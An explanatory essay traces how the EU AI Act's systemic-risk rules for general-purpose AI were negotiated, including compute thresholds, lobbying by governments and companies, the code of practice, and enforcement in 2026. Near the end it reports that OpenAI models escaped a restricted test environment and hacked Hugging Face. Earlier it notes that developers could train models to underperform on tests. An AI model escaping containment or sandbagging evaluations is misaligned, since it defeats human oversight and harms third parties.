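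After the trilogue of 24 October, agreement on tiers seemed close. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Parliament had given up its plan to apply the same rules to all foundation models. Soon afterwards, Bas recalled in the note *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* that the idea of tiers had been "virtually non-existent at the beginning of the process". Bas cited two sources for its recent rise: The Future Society's blueprint and Kai Zenner, the adviser to Axel Voss who had praised FLI's staff a year earlier. Zenner worked for an MEP who took part in the negotiations, so Parliament could have got the idea without a safety group.

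### The compute threshold

The presidency then proposed identifying "very capable" models by the amount of computation used to train them, writing that nobody yet had tools to predict or measure what such models could do. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single step of arithmetic. The presidency suggested setting the threshold at the level of the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, but gave no number. A provider whose model exceeded the threshold could argue that the model did not belong in the top tier, and the AI Office could add a model below the threshold to that tier.

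*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December agreement, credits the "Center for AI Governance", presumably the Centre for the Governance of AI, with introducing the idea of regulating capable models by compute. It also cites a prominent July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold and whose lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the centre. If the credit is right, this is the most direct contribution by a safety group to the trilogue text. But Parliament's leaked April draft had already defined large training runs by computing power, so the negotiators could have known without the centre that compute could matter.

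The negotiators considered values from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a range in which the highest is 100,000 times the lowest. The main proposals in 2023 were:

| Date | Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| July | Anderljung and co-authors | 10^26, as an example |
| October | Bas | 10^24 |
| 17 October | Spanish presidency's plan | No number |
| 30 October | US executive order, for reporting duties | 10^26 |
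| 28 November | Spanish presidency's draft articles | 10^26 |
| 8 December | Provisional agreement | 10^25 |

Bas chose 10^24 FLOP because it would cover about ten existing models from seven organisations, while a threshold ten times lower would add around twenty more, including open-source projects that could not afford to comply. On the estimates Bas used, GPT-4 was the only model above 10^25 FLOP, and none had reached 10^26, the threshold in the presidency's November draft. That draft would therefore have presumed no existing model to be in the top tier on compute alone. The negotiators lowered the threshold to 10^25 in the last ten days of talks. The talks were closed, so it is hard to establish who asked for the change, but the lower threshold suited Parliament and the safety groups better than it suited the governments that wanted no binding rules.

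Companies objected to using training computation as a measure of risk. Google argued in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) that two models trained with the same computation would pose different risks if one developer checked its data for bias and tested the model continuously while the other did neither. Google added that better algorithms were already producing strong small models, so a fixed threshold would miss some dangerous ones. It preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, with the details left to voluntary codes.

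Google was right that compute does not measure risk, and Bas conceded that some narrow systems, such as models for drug discovery, are dangerous despite using little compute. Finding an alternative was harder, though. Google admitted that the tests it preferred were not yet established, and Bas warned that a developer could train a model to do badly on them. Training compute is hard to hide because auditors can compare a company's figure with its hardware, budget and training time. It works best as a first filter, which is how the presidency proposed to use it.

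The prediction that any numerical threshold would go out of date has held up well. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the 2023 threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

### The revolt of November 2023

In early November the presidency turned its plan into draft obligations. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a 7 November proposal to give the Commission exclusive power to enforce some of them, including the power to demand access to a model. The next day, the offices of Tudorache and Benifei sent other MEPs their own criteria for identifying the most powerful models, Euractiv reported.

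The talks broke down on 10 November, when Parliament's negotiators walked out after France, Germany and Italy refused to accept stricter rules for foundation models (Bareis, 2023). Nine days earlier, all three governments had signed the non-binding declaration of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper on 18 November. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models, initially without sanctions, instead of rules in the Act.

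Two young companies strongly influenced this. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up, raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding in May 2023. Its co-founding adviser, former French digital minister Cédric O, wrote that the planned rules would in effect prohibit European large language models. He also helped start an open letter against the rules, which 150 European companies signed. The other company, Germany's Aleph Alpha, had recently raised $500 million. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, told a meeting with French and Italian representatives that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

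Neither company was an obvious target, since Taylor Wessing expected the top tier to affect mainly non-European providers and Mistral had 18 employees. The objection makes more sense if the companies were looking ahead, because both hoped to compete with the American leaders and would then have come under the same rules.

Aleph Alpha had also been more open to regulation in October than the governments were in November. With two other start-ups, it co-signed the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories rejected a compute threshold, partly on the mistaken ground that FLOP counts generally relate to CPUs and not to the GPUs used to train large models. But they proposed requiring developers of closed models to undergo outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards. Developers who published their models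 and risk documentation would have no further duties. The proposal would have been stricter on OpenAI than a code without sanctions.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered with a public campaign, described in its *Save the EU AI Act*. It blamed two years of lobbying by American technology companies, along with French and German firms that wanted to avoid regulation. Uuk and FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn wrote an article arguing that leaving foundation models out of the Act would hurt start-ups. FLI promoted a poll by YouGov and Control AI, another group worried about advanced AI, and said that over 80% of the Europeans polled opposed the three governments' position. It also cited AI experts and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which claims 45,000 members. In *Time*, Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, urged lawmakers to resist the companies.

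The campaign relied mainly on FLI's 2022 argument about the burden on small businesses, which directly countered the French and German claim to be protecting European industry. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future* made a related point, comparing regulating applications alone to inspecting individual rooms while ignoring the design of the building.

The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but relied on codes of practice. The presidency set out draft articles in a note of 28 November, again titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It now used the term "general-purpose AI models" and assured governments that the text contained "only very limited obligations". Providers of models with systemic risk would have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents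 and protect the model against cyberattacks. They could show compliance by following a code that the Commission had approved. Otherwise, they would have to prove it in some other way.

France, Germany and Italy thus got their codes, but as a way to meet legal duties rather than replace them. The obligations also no longer included the October plan's regular testing by vetted outsiders and checks by independent auditors, a gain for the three countries that has received less attention. Independent scrutiny had been FLI's most consistent request since its first draft articles.

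### Who got the meetings

MEPs had registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, according to data Corporate Europe Observatory collected on 12 October. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society. Most took place before Parliament's vote in June. The Commission's most senior officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Ten of the industry meetings were with Google. The technology sector's annual lobbying budget had reached €113 million, about 250 times what FLI declared for its EU advocacy in 2024.

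Safety groups had at most part of civil society's small share of the meetings, though the watchdog did not count them separately. If access decided the outcome, they should have had almost no effect. But the figures leave out national governments, where the November dispute took place, and contacts with advisers such as Zenner. They also record how often people met, not how much each meeting mattered. A single meeting at which an adviser accepts a draft amendment may matter more than ten presentations of ChatGPT. The figures make it unlikely that safety groups prevailed by pressure, but they are compatible with influence through ideas and drafting, particularly where a negotiator already wanted a similar rule.

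### Agreement and adoption

On 1 December the national ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate for the Council presidency, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reported. The last trilogue began on 6 December, and the presidency and the European Parliament's negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 8 December. It set duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with systemic risk, with lighter treatment for open-source models without systemic risk.

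FLI had mixed results on the five requests it made in July. The duties on models no longer depended on high-risk uses, so a provider could not escape them with a disclaimer. The agreement also used a broad definition that did not depend on how a company sold its model, although it added a separate tier for the most capable models. It provided for the AI Office, but as part of the Commission. The negotiators did not adopt FLI's proposals for customer checks or for approval of models by an independent body before sale.

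The deal remained uncertain for another two months. According to Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, the doubt over foundation models ended on 2 February 2024, when the national ambassadors approved the final text. Parliament adopted it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

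## The adopted systemic-risk rules and the dispute over who shaped them

The law published in July 2024 sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Every provider must document its model, give companies building on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, which are the part of the Act closest to the AI safety groups' concerns.

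### The definition and the threshold

Article 3(65) of the final text from the Council of the European Union defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products other companies build on it.

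The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. Under a literal reading, a model that could help someone make a weapon would stop meeting the definition once better models appeared, though it would be just as dangerous as before. The definition sets no minimum severity, so a flaw in an advanced model that made hundreds of recruitment tools discriminate might qualify too.

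Under Article 51, a model belongs in the top tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The law presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

Developers can estimate that figure with a rule of thumb: six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For two model sizes that Meta trained in 2024, the sums are:

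- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold;
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

The smaller model would cross the line with about 24 trillion tokens and no extra parameters.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will. It can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. For models below the threshold, Annex XIII gives the Commission seven criteria: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used in training, the types of input and output, performance on benchmarks (including autonomy and access to tools), reach among businesses, and the number of registered end users.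 The law presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 business users in the EU have access. A model with modest capabilities could therefore be classified as a systemic risk if it is very widely used.

The threshold "should be adjusted over time", according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the Commission's *Article 51* page still sets it at 10^25.

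### The duties on the top tier

Under *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, sale or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
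- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

None of these duties requires a company to stop training a model or to get permission before releasing it. After release, the Commission can have the model evaluated and, under Article 93, request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it.

### Recital 110 and its sources

The definition mentions neither weapons nor loss of control. Both appear in the recitals, which help courts interpret the law but create no duties of their own. The passage on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page mixes two quite different groups of risks:

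- **Catastrophic:** chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; interference with critical infrastructure; loss of control; models that copy themselves or train other models.
- **Democratic and economic:** damage to democratic processes and economic security; disinformation; loss of privacy; discrimination; illegal or false content.

Extinction is absent. The largest harm in the recital is a chain reaction that damages a whole city, community or field of activity.

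The recital lists most of the catastrophic risks after a reference to what "international approaches have so far identified", and it borrows from two of those earlier texts. The phrase "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed on 1 November 2023. The items on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication closely follow a code of conduct that the G7 had issued two days earlier.

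The negotiators did not need a safety group to supply this language, because the EU had already endorsed it. Safety researchers may have helped shape it earlier. In 2021, Clarke and colleagues had asked for the Act to include the word "alignment", which few diplomats would have used then. But any influence they had through the summit in England is much harder to trace than an amendment to the Act.

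The EU had already used the term "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms, which required very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce such risks. That law lists four categories: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and harm to minors and people's well-being. The AI Act instead defines the term generally, which leaves room to include weapons and loss of control but also gives companies and regulators more to argue about.

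The AI Act and the Digital Services Act now overlap, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, thinks the Digital Services Act should come first for risks from ChatGPT's design and use. She thinks the AI Act is still necessary because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how companies build or train models.

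### Requests and outcomes

The safety groups' main requests between 2020 and 2023 fared as follows:

| Request | Adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the original developer, whatever the final use | Articles 53 and 55 bind the model's provider | Met |
| Whistleblower protection | Article 87 applies the existing EU directive | Met |
| Equal duties for all general-purpose systems | Extra duties only for models with systemic risk | Partly met |
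| Rules on harm to society | Article 3(65) includes "society as a whole", but only for the most capable models | Partly met |
| Records of training computation, available to the public | Annex XI requires records, which regulators can request | Partly met |
| A European database of AI incidents | Article 55 requires reports to the AI Office, but no shared database | Partly met |
| An AI Office as a new agency | Article 3(47) makes it a function of the Commission | Partly met |
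| Duties without an open-source exception | Article 53 exempts open models from documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk | Partly met |
| Independent assessment before sale | No independent approval; the Commission may appoint experts under Article 92 | Refused |
| Checks on business customers | No such duty in Articles 53 to 55 | Refused |

The wording on independent assessment is slightly closer to what the groups wanted than the result is. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* reproduces a passage calling for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". But the documentation rules in Annex XI refer to "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, so a provider can do all of it in-house.

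The partial success on harm to society is also narrower than it looks. Clarke and colleagues worried about a biased digital assistant, but the systemic-risk rules cover such an assistant only if it runs on a model in the top tier.

A match between a safety group's request and an article of the Act does not prove that the group influenced the text. AI Now, ALLAI and small-business groups also wanted duties on developers, and the whistleblower directive was already law.

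### Competing explanations

Gabriele Mazzini led the drafting of the Commission's 2021 proposal and has since left the Commission. In an interview with the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* on 12 September 2025, he said that "alarmism and time pressure" do not produce solid laws. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* retells the argument. ChatGPT arrived a week before the Council was due to finish its position, and "apocalyptic scenarios" spread. Lawmakers then added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law, although they could have started a separate one. The Parliament's and Commission's terms were about to end, and everyone wanted a result.

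Silicon Continent includes FLI's pause letter and von der Leyen's remarks about extinction in its account. Mazzini's August 2025 slides, *EU AI Act*, had also listed ChatGPT and the call for a pause alongside Parliament's June 2023 position.

Mazzini saw much of this from the inside, but is hardly a neutral judge of changes to a design that was largely Mazzini's own. The dates support only part of Mazzini's account. The Council had general-purpose AI in its draft a year before ChatGPT, and the core of Parliament's rules predates the pause letter. Haste is a better explanation for the last weeks, when the compute threshold fell tenfold in ten days. Not every critic of the Act blames the late additions. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon favours cancelling the Act and also finds big problems in its basic legal concepts.

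On its own, ChatGPT's popularity explains the timing of the rules well but their content poorly. Once voters were using a general-purpose system, MEPs could hardly pass an AI law that ignored it. But they could have simply added AI-written text to the high-risk list, as the lead negotiators first tried to do. The chatbot's popularity gave lawmakers no obvious reason to set a compute threshold or worry about self-replication.

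Platform law accounts for much of the structure, including the term "systemic risk" and the model for central enforcement by the Commission. The Spanish presidency's two user thresholds are the same as those in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on dominant platforms, and Annex XIII retains the threshold for business users. However, platform law focuses on how many people a service reaches, so it does not explain why the Act's main test is what a model can do.

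The wider demand for duties on developers matches Article 53 more closely than Article 55. A small firm building a recruitment tool needs to know what the underlying model can and cannot do, and Article 53 requires the model's provider to tell it. So many others made this demand that some version of the article would probably have passed without the safety groups. Article 55's requirement to protect a model from theft does little for the recruitment firm, but it matters a great deal to anyone who fears that the model could help build a weapon.

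Lisa Fenner finds that civil society was split between groups focused on rights and groups focused on existential risk. They disagreed more about why AI needed rules than about which rules they wanted. Even AlgorithmWatch, which dismissed the talk of doom as a distraction, wanted rules for general-purpose AI. FLI replied to such critics that people could work on present and future harms together.

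That answer has held up fairly well for the Act itself. Recital 110 includes discrimination and nuclear weapons in the same sentence, and the negotiators did not drop one to include the other. The objection is stronger against how the Act was later put into practice, because the people applying such broad rules have to decide which risks to examine first.

### The code of practice and the AI Office

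The general-purpose AI code of practice is dated 10 July 2025, and the Commission's guidelines on who must comply followed on 18 July, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers, while the third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

Companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, though signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The code thus gives the catastrophic risks in Recital 110 priority over the others listed there. It also restores some of the outside scrutiny that negotiators had removed from the Act, because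 signatories must generally bring in independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators.

People close to the safety groups helped write the Code of Practice. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, chaired one of the working groups, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of another. These roles were more direct than any recorded in the Act's negotiation, when the groups could only send papers to the people drafting the text.

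In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, published by MLex in March, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism and that the movement's focus on catastrophe "holds increasing sway". Such links may be anything from a former job to shared friends, and they do not show that an official would treat a company differently. The views of staff who joined later cannot explain how the negotiators wrote the Act, but they may well affect which risks the office investigates first.

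The Act's advisory bodies are more mixed. The Scientific Panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has worked at The Future Society, and its chair comes from the Cambridge group. But Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two co-chairs.

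### Enforcement and amendment in 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

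The new powers came just after a serious incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, formerly one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

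It is unclear whether the Act covered the incident. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development, but the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research or development before putting them on the market. A model could therefore break into another company's computers before it counts as a general-purpose AI model under the Act. This is a large gap for the safety groups, since FLI's pause letter was about training new systems, which happens well before they reach the market.

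Limited resources also constrain enforcement. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone working on AI safety. By October, Axel Voss, who negotiated the Act for the centre-right, was saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

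The EU has since amended the Act for the first time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, says that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2028, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026). Lawmakers also banned "nudifier" tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

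The delay has reversed the order of the Commission's original plan, which put high-risk uses such as recruitment first and left out general-purpose AI. At the end of 2026 the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models, but most of the rules for high-risk uses do not yet apply. Digital rights groups therefore have reason to complain about priorities, although the official reasons for the delay are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

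The next dispute may be about who pays when AI causes harm. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In October, Uuk and Benifei discussed the gaps in Europe's rules with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Voss has complained that the EU is neglecting liability, and other MEPs have proposed adding liability provisions to the Act.
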